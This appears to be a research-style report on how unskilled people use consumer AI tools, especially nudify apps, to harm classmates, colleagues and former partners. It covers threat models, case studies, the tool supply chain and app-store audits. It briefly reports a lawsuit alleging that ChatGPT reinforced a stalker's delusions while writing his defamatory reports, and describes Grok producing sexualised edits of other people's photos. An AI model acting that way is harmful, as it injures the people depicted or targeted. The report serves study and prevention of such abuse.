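# Low-skill peer misuse of AI: its place in threat models and how to measure it

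## Threat models and the ordinary user

Low-skill peer misuse of AI occurs when people with no technical training use consumer AI products to deliberately harm someone they know, such as a classmate, colleague or former partner. The best-documented form is schoolboys making fake nude images of girls in their year. Researchers and companies that plan for AI misuse write mostly about other dangers, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some critics say they overlook harm that ordinary users already do.

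One of the first cases to become public took place at Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) gives the fullest account, drawn from court papers. A 15-year-old girl and her family allege, in a lawsuit against a boy at the school and his parents, that he asked to connect with her private Instagram account that summer and she accepted. They allege that he copied photographs of her and several other girls from their accounts, used an AI app to turn them into fake nude images in which the girls were identifiable, and shared the images with schoolmates in a Snapchat group.

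The number of girls is uncertain. Francesca Mani, one of them and then 14, told CNN there were more than 30 (*High schooler calls for AI regulations after manipulated pornographic images*, 2023); the school declined to give a figure. A local television report gave seven confirmed victims and possibly more than 30 (Yané, *Officials*, 2023). Students told administrators about the images on October 20. Mani's mother said the district suspended the accused boy for one or two days. Police confirmed that they would not bring criminal charges, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Mani and her mother went on to campaign for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that makes distributing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

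By December 2024, CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image* had identified nearly 30 cases similar to Westfield's in American schools over 20 months. In a 2026 suit against a Pennsylvania private school, families alleged that male students had generated hundreds of images of at least 59 girls (Law360, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*).

Mani told Yané that she had expected this sort of thing from "creeps online" and never from a classmate. Her expectation was in effect a threat model, and it was wrong about who would do it.

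### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who might harm whom, by what means and in what steps. Threat models are well established in computer security. The Cyber Kill Chain, for example, divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the victim to achieving the attacker's goal, so that defenders can look for a stage to interrupt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) similarly describes threat modeling for AI as working out the pathways by which a threat leads to harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defense, adds that a useful model should include the real-world feasibility and cost of the misuse, the motives and abilities of the people involved, and concrete scenarios.

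Together, these requirements give a threat model six parts. The *actor* is the person or group who does the harm, and the *motive* is what they want from it. The *means* are the tools, knowledge, money and access they need. The *steps* are what they must do, in order. The *target* is whoever suffers, and the *harm* is what happens to them. The table lists these parts for Westfield and for the case AI developers have studied most closely, in which a person seeks a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

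| Part | Westfield, 2023 | A person seeking a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A high school student | An individual or small group, often imagined as a novice with some scientific education |
| Motive | Not on the public record; he shared the images with schoolmates | Mass killing, terror or coercion |
| Means | A consumer app and classmates' own photos | AI advice, plus materials, equipment, practical laboratory skill, money and time |
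| Steps | Few and quick, with no specialist work | Many, over a long period; failure at one can end the attempt |
| Target | Girls he knew | A population, mostly strangers |
| Harm | Distress, loss of trust and damage to reputation, with copies that may never disappear | Potentially mass casualties |

The left-hand column records alleged events and the right-hand one a scenario, so the two differ in certainty as well as in content. They also differ in where the difficulty lies. An aspiring bioweaponeer faces a long series of obstacles, and an analyst wants to know whether AI removes one that would otherwise have stopped them. At Westfield hardly any obstacle was left to remove. A rough formula makes the contrast plain:

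expected harm ≈ number of people who try × share of them who succeed × harm per success

For a biological weapon, the number of people who try and the share who succeed are both, one hopes, very small, but the harm from a success is enormous. AI is dangerous in this case chiefly because it might raise the share who succeed. For fake nude images, that share is already high, and the harm, though grave for the girl depicted, reaches one person or one class at a time. The total harm therefore depends mostly on how many people try. This number is called participation, and a test of what a model can do does not estimate it.

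The target row leaves out another difference. At Westfield, knowing the girls helped the boy misuse the app, because it gave him access to a private account and an audience that also knew them. It also made the injury worse. Yiota Souras, chief legal officer of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, told CBS News that the harm is amplified in a school because the person responsible is a peer, so the victim loses trust in those around her. The girls could not have protected themselves by using the app more carefully, since they never used it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, discusses an almost identical case in Almendralejo, Spain, also in 2023. It points out that safeguards that depend on who the user is, such as a special mode for children, do not protect a child who appears only in the picture. The study proposes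 checking for the depicted person's consent and restricting what the system will generate.

Even the word "novice" means different things in the two columns. Zhang quotes OpenAI's safety policy, which defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's, which gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Zhang grades actors on technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A tenth-grader with a phone would rank at or near the bottom on all six, but that did not prevent the harm.

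### The tools, the images and the rules

Apps like the one in the Westfield suit use a generative image model, a program that has learned from a very large number of pictures how to produce new ones or alter existing ones. A nudify tool is an app or website that uses such a model solely to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude image. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from software that a user installs and configures, and both of these from a service that someone else runs and the user only visits. The site named in the Westfield suit was a service, the type that requires the least from its user. Minnesota law reflects this difference. As Mai and colleagues explain, it bars the owners of websites and apps from letting people nudify an identifiable person, but exempts services that require substantial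 technical or artistic skill from the user.

Some image models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them. The company that released such a model cannot see how people use their copies or take them back, whereas a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts. This difference matters for any plan that relies on the developer to stop misuse, because the firm selling a harmful service may not be the one that trained the underlying model.

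Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real person, authentic or fake, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, and in many countries the term includes images made with AI. Mai and colleagues use NCII only for adults, but the Take It Down Act also covers identifiable children, so a fake nude image of a 14-year-old can be both NCII and CSAM. However, whether an image counts as child pornography under federal law depends on the definition of "sexually explicit conduct," and Souras worried that some of the output of nudify sites would fall outside it.

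A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if they appear. Zhang counted twelve developers with such policies in April 2026, nearly all with triggers for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Many of the tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the means they had before. In a typical uplift trial, researchers compare the performance of a group given access to AI models with that of a group given only internet search.

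An incident database, by contrast, is a public collection of reported cases in which AI has already caused or nearly caused harm. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, contributors submit news reports and volunteer editors group them by event. The Westfield case is Incident 597. A case that no journalist covered is unlikely to appear in the database.

### The claim in three parts

The claim at issue is roughly that AI threat modeling concentrates on rare and severe attacks, that much of the harm seen so far comes from unskilled people using consumer apps, and that developers should therefore give these people more attention. These are three separate assertions, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

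The factual claim is that ordinary people with ordinary apps account for much of the harm that AI misuse has done to date. Some evidence supports this. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 fake sexual items on an anonymous forum and found that 55.8 percent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier work. They interpret this as a spread into users' own social circles. However, the earlier studies looked at dedicated nudification platforms and collections of downloadable models, so part of the difference may come from where the researchers looked rather than from a change over time. A target who is not famous may also be a stranger to the person who requested the picture. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, call such harms well documented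 but find that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. The word "much" in the factual claim is also ambiguous. It could refer to the number of cases, the number of victims or the total suffering, and the claim could be true by one measure and false by another.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) bears on the claim that experts neglect peer misuse. It compares the harms in the AI Incident Database with the risks that researchers list in academic frameworks and those that developers mention when they publish models. Malicious use made up 22 percent of the recorded harms, 17 percent of the researchers' risks and only 4 percent of the developers'. But malicious use is a much wider category than peer misuse, and fraud, scams and political disinformation are prominent in it. The developers were also the thousands of people and firms that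 post models on a public hosting site, few of whom write formal threat models.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) makes the related argument that policy aimed at models requiring great computing power leaves gaps for small ones. Puri simulated the computing needs of voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and other campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Puri's concern is the size of the model, but a boy who visits a website has no reason to know whether he is using a large model or a small one.

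Even a lopsided focus is not necessarily neglect. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed their latest edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and intend it to complement assessments with a broader remit. If others cover the ordinary user, this is a sensible division of labor. To establish neglect, a critic has to show that nobody covers the ordinary user, or that those who do lack the power to act. Nudify sites are a hard case, since an operator that sells the harmful function has little reason to treat its own customers as a threat. The operators of the site in the Westfield suit told visitors that they must be adults and have permission to use other people's photos. They also claimed that the site could not process images of minors, but did not reply when CBS News asked for evidence.

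The third claim is that developers of advanced AI should give low-skill peer misuse a larger place in their planning. This does not follow from the other two claims. Pandemics started with AI's help could deserve most of a safety team's time even if none has ever occurred, because a single one might outweigh every other harm on the list. A harm can also be common and neglected but best addressed by schools, police, app stores or payment companies. However, if a modest effort by developers would protect many people from peer misuse, that could be reason enough to give it a larger place, even if it is neither the largest harm nor a neglected one.

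## What counts as low-skill peer misuse

An act is low-skill peer misuse if the user has no special skill, targets someone they know, and uses the AI tool through its ordinary interface, meaning the buttons, text boxes and upload forms that every customer sees. Misuse must also be deliberate, but the user need not want to do lasting damage. It is enough to go ahead knowing that the other person has not agreed and would object.

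The skill condition covers the whole act, from finding the material to doing the harm. Someone who can upload a photo and post in a group chat meets it. Without this condition, the category would include a programmer who trains an image model on photographs of a former girlfriend, and a safeguard that stops a tenth-grader may not stop him.

A perpetrator knows the target if the two have some connection apart from the misuse itself, such as a shared school, workplace, family or past relationship. They need not be friends or equals. Without this condition, the category would also include fake nude images of film stars, romance scams and much online fraud.

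The interface condition is needed even though people without skill mostly use products as they come. Ordinary use includes typing anything into the text box, but not altering the model's files. A technically able friend can set up an altered open-weight model for someone who couldn't have done it alone. That user is unskilled, but there is no consumer product involved and so no product maker who could have stepped in. The skill condition is needed too, because a professional film editor can work entirely through the menus of a consumer app and still get a result that depends on years of practice.

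### Neighboring threats

Several other threats share some of these features. The table compares them with the typical school case.

| Case | No special skill | Knows the target | Ordinary interface | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy makes fake nude images of classmates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A novice seeks a biological weapon with a chatbot's help | No, since the laboratory work remains | Usually not | Yes, for the chatbot | Yes |
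| An unskilled cybercriminal sends AI-written phishing emails | Mostly | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes |
| An organized group blackmails teenagers with fake nude images | Varies | No | Often | Yes |
| An employee's AI-drafted complaint wrongly accuses a colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the employee knows it is wrong |

A novice seeking a weapon does not count as a low-skill user, even though he too types questions into an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot gives him only advice, whereas a nudify tool produces the harmful image itself, which the user then only has to send to someone.

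An unskilled cybercriminal differs from the schoolboy mainly in that he wants money and will take it from anyone. In a study of abusive partners, Bellini points out that the designers of anti-phishing and anti-fraud systems mostly had such financially motivated adversaries in mind, and that these systems can overlook social goals such as coercion and control. Making an attack unprofitable does not deter someone who isn't seeking money.

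Sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, is harder to separate from peer misuse because the tools can be identical. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, write that nudify tools are often used both by young people to make images of their peers and to make images for extortion. They cite an analysis by the child-safety organization Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which found threats involving fabricated sexual images of the child in 11 percent of the financial sextortion reports with identifiable tactics. The category includes a classmate who makes such a threat but excludes a distant gang using the same app, because the gang's members do not know the child.

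Accidental harm is excluded because nobody meant to act against the person who suffers. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of generative AI for young people into four pathways, including interpersonal harm, in which AI helps one person hurt another, and autonomous harm, in which the system itself does the damage. Peer misuse belongs wholly to the interpersonal pathway. An act is not accidental just because the person didn't understand its consequences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues observe that adolescents often make explicit images of peers without fully understanding the possible consequences. They still chose to make the images, though their limited understanding is relevant to how severely a school should treat them.

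Companies that police online content tend to divide it by type of harm, regardless of whether the attacker and victim know each other. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts from five fields: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Experts in all five thought that generative AI empowers attackers, in part by making harmful content easier to produce. In this scheme, CSAM and cyberbullying come under child safety, while non-consensual explicit imagery comes under hate and harassment, so the Westfield images could go to either. A company organized this way might handle a lot of peer misuse without counting it as a single category, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company neglects it.

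### The precedent in research on partner abuse

Security researchers studied a similar adversary before generative AI came into wide use. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They identified 27 types of attack. Most required only basic computing skills, such as guessing a password, looking through an unlocked phone or setting up a fake Facebook profile. The most technically advanced attacks relied on ready-made tools that anyone could find online. All the survivors were women recruited at centers that help victims, so the study is good evidence of what abusers do but weak evidence of how common each attack is.

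Freed and colleagues used these accounts to define what they call the UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversary. This attacker gets into the victim's phone or account with a password that he has guessed, remembered or forced out of her. He then does only what the user interface allows, without exploiting software flaws to gain extra powers or using forensic tools. Password protection does not stop him because he already has the password. Hutchings has since argued in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that engineers build security to protect systems from unauthorized users, but in a violent relationship the administrator is often the threat.

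Applying the term to AI apps broadens its original meaning. Freed and colleagues used it for someone with access to the victim's own device or account, and they treated ready-made spying apps as a separate threat. The boy with a nudify tool is an ordinary customer who doesn't break into anything. Freed and colleagues suggest that a service could look for signs that the person using an account is not its rightful owner, but that defense would not work here because the boy is using his own account.

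The limit on the attacker does carry over. He can use only the functions the designer has put on the screen, so removing a function takes it away from him. Freed and colleagues propose safety reviews in which an engineer takes the abuser's point of view, tries to hurt someone with each new feature, and then looks for changes that hinder abusers with as little inconvenience to legitimate users as possible. Such a review could work for a general image editor whose maker wants to prevent abuse, but it is of little use when the abusive function is the whole product.

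*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) widened the subject from violent partners to families, friends, roommates and carers. It defines a threat as intimate when one member of such a relationship violates another's privacy. These threats have four common features: the attacker's motives tend to be emotional, the two people often share physical space, one usually has power over the other, and the attacker knows a lot about the victim. Emotional motives change the usual calculation of whether an attack is worth the effort. Schneier recalls that as a child he tried the combinations of a padlock at home until it opened. There were ten thousand, which might discourage a burglar, but he was bored and had no deadline.

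Peer misuse overlaps with intimate threats but is not a subset of them. Levy and Schneier count well-meant and even unintended intrusions as intimate threats, such as a worried parent checking a teenager's messages, and these are not misuse in the sense used here. Peer misuse can involve classmates who have hardly spoken and so are not intimates, and a fake image need not reveal any private fact. The power relation can also differ, since classmates are nominally equals and a pupil who attacks a teacher is attacking someone with authority over him.

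Levy and Schneier also provide an early parallel to the complaint about AI threat modeling. They cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together considered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. A research field can therefore list many kinds of attacker and still miss one who lives with the victim, though this doesn't show whether AI developers have done the same.

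### Why knowing the victim replaces skill

A stranger who wants to hurt a particular person has to find material, access and a way to reach people whose opinion matters to the victim. Someone who knows the victim already has much of this, and the AI tool replaces the skill they would otherwise need to edit pictures, sound or text.

Photographs are the clearest example, as the Westfield lawsuit shows. In the partner-abuse study, at least 28 participants described abusers who had stolen personal content from victims' devices, including intimate images. Knowing the victim is becoming less of an advantage here, though, because many people now post usable pictures of themselves publicly.

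Similarly, account security questions about a first pet or a mother's maiden name stop strangers far better than they stop relatives and former partners. Levy and Schneier mention a Facebook check that asked users to identify people in photographs, which a partner could often pass as easily as the account's owner.

An attacker who knows someone's routines and private references can use them to choose when to make contact and what to say. Survivors told Freed and colleagues of abusers who called them at work or in the middle of the night. Some abusers posted coded threats that the victim understood at once but a moderator would have read as harmless. An automated filter has the same difficulty, because the meaning depends on a shared history to which it has no access.

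The audience may matter most, as it did at Westfield. Freed and colleagues found that abusers who exposed intimate images sometimes chose friends, family, colleagues or classmates as the audience because that would be especially humiliating. Someone who knows the victim also knows which lie the people around her are likely to believe.

### Hard cases

Some people who want a fake image ask a skilled stranger to make it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention a trade in custom orders for AI-made CSAM, and users of the anonymous forum that Cui, Wu and Zhang studied asked others there to produce fake sexual images. The requester may be unskilled and know the victim but does not operate the tool, and the maker operates it but does not know the victim, so neither meets all three conditions. A commissioned image therefore falls outside the strict category, even though the victim's injury may be the same.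 A count of peer misuse should list commissions separately because removing a consumer app would not stop them, while the forum and the maker can refuse requests.

A teenager who makes a fake nude image of herself has not acted against anyone else. Her case fits better in Yu and colleagues' separate pathway for AI-facilitated harm to oneself, although the image may still be CSAM in law. If a boyfriend pressured her into making it, it would be reasonable to count him as the misuser, because he would be using the tool through her, much as the abusers in the New York study forced partners to unlock their own phones.

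Low-skill peer misuse extends beyond sexual images to fake recordings of school staff. In February 2023, three students at Carmel High School, north of New York City, posted AI-made videos on TikTok that appeared to show the principal of a nearby middle school making violent, racist remarks about Black students. The students allegedly broke no laws, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database. *Racist, ominous video of principal was really student-made deepfake, NY school says* (Mahoning Matters, 2023) reports that some parents thought the school district had responded too slowly, and that one complained that nobody had warned families of a possible threat. If the students used unmodified consumer software, the case meets the skill and interface conditions. The principal ran a different school, so his connection with the students was looser than that between classmates, but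 he was a local figure and their audience knew who he was.

In a Maryland case, the relationship was closer and the motive clearer. Police in Baltimore County accused the athletic director of Pikesville High School of cloning the principal's voice to fake a recording of racist and antisemitic comments. Fortune (2024) reported that the recording came out after the principal had raised concerns about the man's work and alleged misuse of school funds. It reached some teachers by email before it spread on social media. The principal went on leave, and police guarded his house. Education Week (2024) reported that people shared the clip more than 27,000 times and threatened the principal and his family. Although the alleged attacker was an adult colleague and the fake was audio sent by email, the case has the same structure as Westfield, in that a false recording of a familiar person went first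 to people who knew him.

Schools and legislators have begun to recognize this wider range. *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect* (Carson, 2026) reports that on July 1, 2026, Illinois extended its definition of cyberbullying to AI-generated content, a term not limited to sexual images. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) describes survey results suggesting that many educators know little about the danger.

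Harassment written with a chatbot is harder to identify. The clearest case is a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend had ChatGPT write false clinical-style reports portraying her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous. She says he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, and that he could not have produced such long and authoritative-looking documents so quickly without the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs.

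According to these allegations, the man needed no special skill, knew his target very well and used an ordinary chatbot. It is less clear whether he acted deliberately, because the woman also alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Yu and colleagues would probably classify that part as escalating mutual harm, a pathway in which long use of a chatbot reinforces bad behavior. He may have believed everything in the reports, but his conduct was still deliberate under the definition if he knew that she had not agreed to their circulation and would object.

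The nearest documented case of AI-generated text aimed at a colleague may not count as peer misuse. Information Age reported on a software developer whose employment dispute went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. He had sent several managers a series of emails, which the tribunal called "lengthy and perplexing," raising unrelated grievances that included an accusation that a colleague had tried to hit him in 2019. The tribunal found that he had generated the emails with the help of AI, which he did not deny. Such emails could wear down the people who receive them or harm the person they accuse. But if he believed what he wrote and wanted his employer to act on it, the emails were a complaint rather than peer misuse.

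Chatbots can make honest complaints harder to tell from malicious ones. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that AI-drafted workplace grievances are likely to sound aggressive, to present small problems as legal wrongs and sometimes to include false assertions. An honest employee can therefore send a letter that reads like an attack, while a malicious one can ask for a calm, professional letter full of lies. Anyone who recognizes a classmate in a fake nude image can tell that it is misuse, but judging a letter about a colleague requires finding out whether it is true and what its sender knew.

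## How consumer tools removed the need for skill

People made fake nude images long before generative AI, but making a convincing one of a classmate took practice with photo-editing software. From 2017 on, successive tools automated more of the work, and by 2023 an ordinary user needed only a photograph and a website.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the process into four steps: the perpetrator gets a tool, gets a photo of the target, generates the fake in private and then distributes it through another channel. Each step used to take some effort, such as technical work or finding somewhere to post the result. Fontana and colleagues have fairly recent tools in mind, but the steps also fit older methods, as the table shows. The dates are approximate, and the older methods did not disappear when new ones arrived.

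| Stage | Get a tool | Get a photo | Generate | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | Buy and learn an editing program | A face and a matching body | Slow, skilled work | Separate step |
| Face-swap software, from 2017 | Free, but hard to set up | Often many images of the target | Automatic, with uneven results | Separate step |
| Downloadable image models with add-ons, from 2022 | Free, but the user must install it | As few as 20 photos | Realistic results in minutes | Separate step |
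| Hosted nudify services, widespread from 2023 | Open a website | One photo | A few clicks | Separate step |
| Assistant inside a social network, from 2025 | Already there | One photo, often already posted | A short typed request | Automatic if the reply is public |

### From photo editing to a single photo

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how skilled users of early editing programs stitched one person's face to another's body. Face-swap software automated this, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that early versions still demanded a lot of expertise and gave inconsistent results. Beginners could get help from online communities, including one on Reddit that had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018.

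Apps became easy to use before their images became reliable. An undressing app from 2019 had over 95,000 active users, although it could not produce pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Ding and colleagues add that the less realistic fakes of that period still seriously harmed the people in them.

Realism improved sharply in 2022 with diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise from pictures. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written description. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept it on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data and blocked explicit requests. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people. In August, Stability AI released a comparable model with open weights. It came with a filter against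 sexual content, but people who ran their own copies could remove it.

At first, people mostly misused the new model to depict celebrities. Depicting someone less famous usually required fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. One form of fine-tuning takes little computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on that works alongside it. An add-on trained on photos of one person lets anyone who downloads it generate new pictures of that person.

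Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured the trade in these add-ons and other model variants. They collected the public descriptions of all 34,439 variants on one large hosting site that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. These variants were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a closer study of two popular model families on two sites, they labeled 2,083 variants as depicting real people, 96 percent of them women. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photos, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

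For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they inferred each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15 percent of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy," while very few had an openly explicit tag, perhaps because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Download counts also don't show how many images people made with the variants.

Add-ons for famous targets spread skill efficiently, since one person did the training and thousands could use the result. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one variant, while a single user had shared 975. But nobody is likely to have uploaded an add-on for a girl in the tenth grade. A classmate would have had to gather the photos, install the software and train one himself, which is well beyond most teenagers. Cui and colleagues suggest that celebrities were the easiest targets because training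 required many clear photographs, and that tools working from a single image ended that difference.

### What the nudify websites ask of a user

Hosted nudify services reduced all of this to uploading a photo. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when one photo and an internet connection became enough to target any woman.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of these services in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They took lists of nudify websites from charities and from articles ranking the "top" apps, and examined the 20 that were still online in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, from the landing page to the attempt to delete an account, and recorded what it offered and what it asked for. Two researchers examined the first ten sites separately and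 agreed closely. They uploaded no photos, so the study documents what the sites advertised but not how well the product worked.

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialized in undressing women. Half offered to place the photographed person in a sexual scene. Four sites let users start generating images without logging in, and 12 let them log in with a Google account.

Most of the safeguards were statements for the user to accept. Fourteen sites asked visitors to confirm with one click that they were adults, and six never asked. Ten sites said in their terms of service that the user needed the consent of the person in the photo, but only seven mentioned consent during ordinary use. Seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, but only in their terms of service. None of the sites checked whether the person had consented. A boy with a classmate's photo could therefore have passed every safeguard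 by giving false answers.

Money was a slightly bigger hurdle. Eight sites offered a free nude image but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the user paid. At the cheapest paid level, the average price was 31 cents an image. The one site where a human "expert" did the work with AI tools charged $20, about 65 times as much. The gap gives a rough idea of what a customer saves when software replaces a skilled person, though it relies on a single site. Payment methods may have deterred some teenagers, since five sites took only cryptocurrency, but others accepted PayPal or ordinary cards.

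Gibson and colleagues call the typical customer a "UI-bound adversary", a term from research on partner abuse for someone who can do only what the user interface allows. On these sites, however, customers can do everything they came to do through the interface.

### Editing apps and general assistants

Many apps that can produce such images do not advertise this ability. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports on a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps marketed as harmless fun. They could make fake nudes with 109, and another 16 refused some attempts but not all. A teenager may already have a suitable tool on his phone, installed for another reason.

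General chatbots can edit photos too. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* report that people had used two leading chatbots to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. An assistant built into a social network shortens the process further. In late 2025, users of X turned its assistant, Grok, on other people's photos. Fontana and colleagues observe that the tool is part of the platform, the source photo is often already there, and the output is itself a public post. This leaves the user no time to look at the image before deciding whether to share it.

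This last saving matters most to someone who wants a large audience. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that public humiliation was a common motive among people requesting sexual deepfakes, some of whom posted the results openly to do as much damage as possible. A schoolboy gains less from it because he already has an audience in a group chat. He benefits more from the earlier savings in getting a tool and generating the image.

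### The open-weight models underneath

The skilled work moved to the people who build and maintain the websites, and many of them seem to have started from models that someone else had trained. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer releases an open-weight model, hosting sites distribute it, other people alter it to produce sexual content, and app makers build on the altered versions. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold access to their systems, which allows a newcomer to open a nudify site without having a model.

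It is uncertain how far nudify services depend on open-weight models. Gibson and colleagues report that many of the sites referred to open-source models as their foundation. But Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection, and they point out that the services do not specify which model they use.

Evidence from finished images is suggestive but omits the most relevant kind of image. Cui and colleagues ran sexual fakes from 4chan through a commercial detector that estimates which model made them. It attributed 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to one family of open-weight models and 66.5 percent of the videos to another open-weight model. The researchers excluded real photographs in which only the clothing had been changed, the kind of edit nudify sites typically sell, because the detector is unreliable on them.

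If the dependence is real, a developer's decisions could affect what a website can offer, even though its customers never deal with the developer. Stability AI's releases are the nearest thing to a test. The company trained its first open-weight image models on loosely filtered internet data that included pornography and some CSAM. For the next version, released in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. Users complained, and the company appears to have relaxed the filter for a model it released in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large hosting site for sexual images made with each generation of models and got more than 179,000 results for the first, 128 for the filtered version and at least 300,000 for the 2023 model.

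They acknowledge that design changes or users' tastes may explain part of the difference. The searches also covered sexual images of any kind, including those of people who do not exist. Even so, the drop is so large that filtering very probably accounts for much of it. Misuse is still possible after filtering because someone with enough skill can train the missing ability back in, but someone has to do that work before an unskilled person can benefit.

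Withdrawing a model after its release achieves much less. In May 2025, the main hosting site in the Oxford study announced that it would remove all models of real people, according to a note later added to Hawkins and colleagues' press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Ding and colleagues report that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and put them on another host. In an archive of sexual models, Cui and colleagues found that the original hosts had deleted 63 percent of the files at least once, but all the files were still available.

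### Who earns money along the chain

The people who train add-ons earn little from sharing them. Hawkins and colleagues counted about $1,500 in total tips from users of the hosting site to the makers of celebrity variants, for models downloaded almost 15 million times. Some makers may earn more from private commissions, which the count omits. Most of the visible money goes to those who sell an easy interface and to the companies that supply those sellers.

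Every site in Gibson and colleagues' sample was a business. Eight paid affiliates, outsiders who bring in customers through a personal link. Six of those eight disclosed their terms, which gave affiliates between 25 and 50 percent of the resulting revenue. Five sites gave two or three free images to any user who recruited a friend. In a school, such an offer would give a boy who has used the site a reason to tell others about it, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

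Mainstream companies support the nudify trade, often without intending to. Ding and colleagues cite a journalists' audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's login service worked on 53. The journalists estimated the nudify economy at more than $36 million. Social networks have carried thousands of advertisements for nudify apps, and 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that simple searches on Google and Bing also lead to the tools. Payment firms take a fee on each purchase they process. Any of these companies could make the tools harder for an unskilled user to access without changing the underlying model.

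Apple and Google both ban nudify apps from their app stores, but audits in 2026 found many still available. In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing. According to Ding and colleagues, the apps had earned $117 million from more than 705 million downloads, and both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

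The project repeated the exercise in April by searching the stores for terms that a would-be user might try. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40 percent of all these apps could undress women in tests. The stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested searches that led to more. Apple and Google earn money from the advertisements and take a share of what users pay inside the apps. In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy organization EPIC (2026), asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the two companies.

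The download figures do not measure misuse, because many of these apps also have innocent uses, and a person who downloads a face-swapping app may never use it to make a fake nude. The audits are good evidence that people can find a capable tool with a short search, but they do not show how many people use one to hurt somebody.

### Borrowing skill from a stranger

Someone who cannot or will not use an app can still hire someone with the right skills. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of one large freelance site, found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content, most with features that would allow deepfakes of real people. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Much of this market serves people who sell adult content on subscription platforms, so these figures mainly show that the skill is for hire and do not measure peer misuse.

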